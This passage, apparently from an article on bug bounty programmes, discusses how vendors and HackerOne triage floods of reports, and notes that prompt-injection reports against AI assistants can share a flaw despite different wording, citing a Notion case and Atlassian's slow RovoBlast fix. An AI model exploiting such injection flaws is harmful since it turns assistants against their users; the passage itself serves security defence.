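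Better sorting would change that result, and several programmes are trying it. Microsoft asks finders to include the conversation's ID, which they can get by typing a short command, so its analysts can find the exact exchange. For Android and Chrome, Google has asked for shorter reports containing little more than a working demonstration, and has moved rewards towards flaws that automated tools struggle to find. GitHub now rewards low-risk findings with merchandise instead of cash. Ng's *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* describes a harsher method at Firedancer, a cryptocurrency project where finders must destroy one token for every report they want considered for a bounty. That would deter spam, but it would also deter people with good findings who can't afford a token, such as some students.

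HackerOne has begun checking finders' identities and using AI agents to close spam and obvious duplicates. Closing reports automatically needs care when they concern assistants, because injections with different wording may exploit the same flaw, and ones that look almost identical may depend on different tools. An automated system could repeat the mistake that HackerOne's staff apparently made with the Notion report, and much faster. Vendors could check for such mistakes by having a person review a random sample of the closed reports, and could publish how many were valid.

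Even a perfect report queue only identifies flaws, which the vendor must still fix. Most of the delay in fixing RovoBlast came after Atlassian had triaged the report, and even a much larger bounty would not have given its engineers more time. Users of a vendor with a backlog of confirmed flaws would probably gain more from money spent on repairs and retesting than from a higher bounty.
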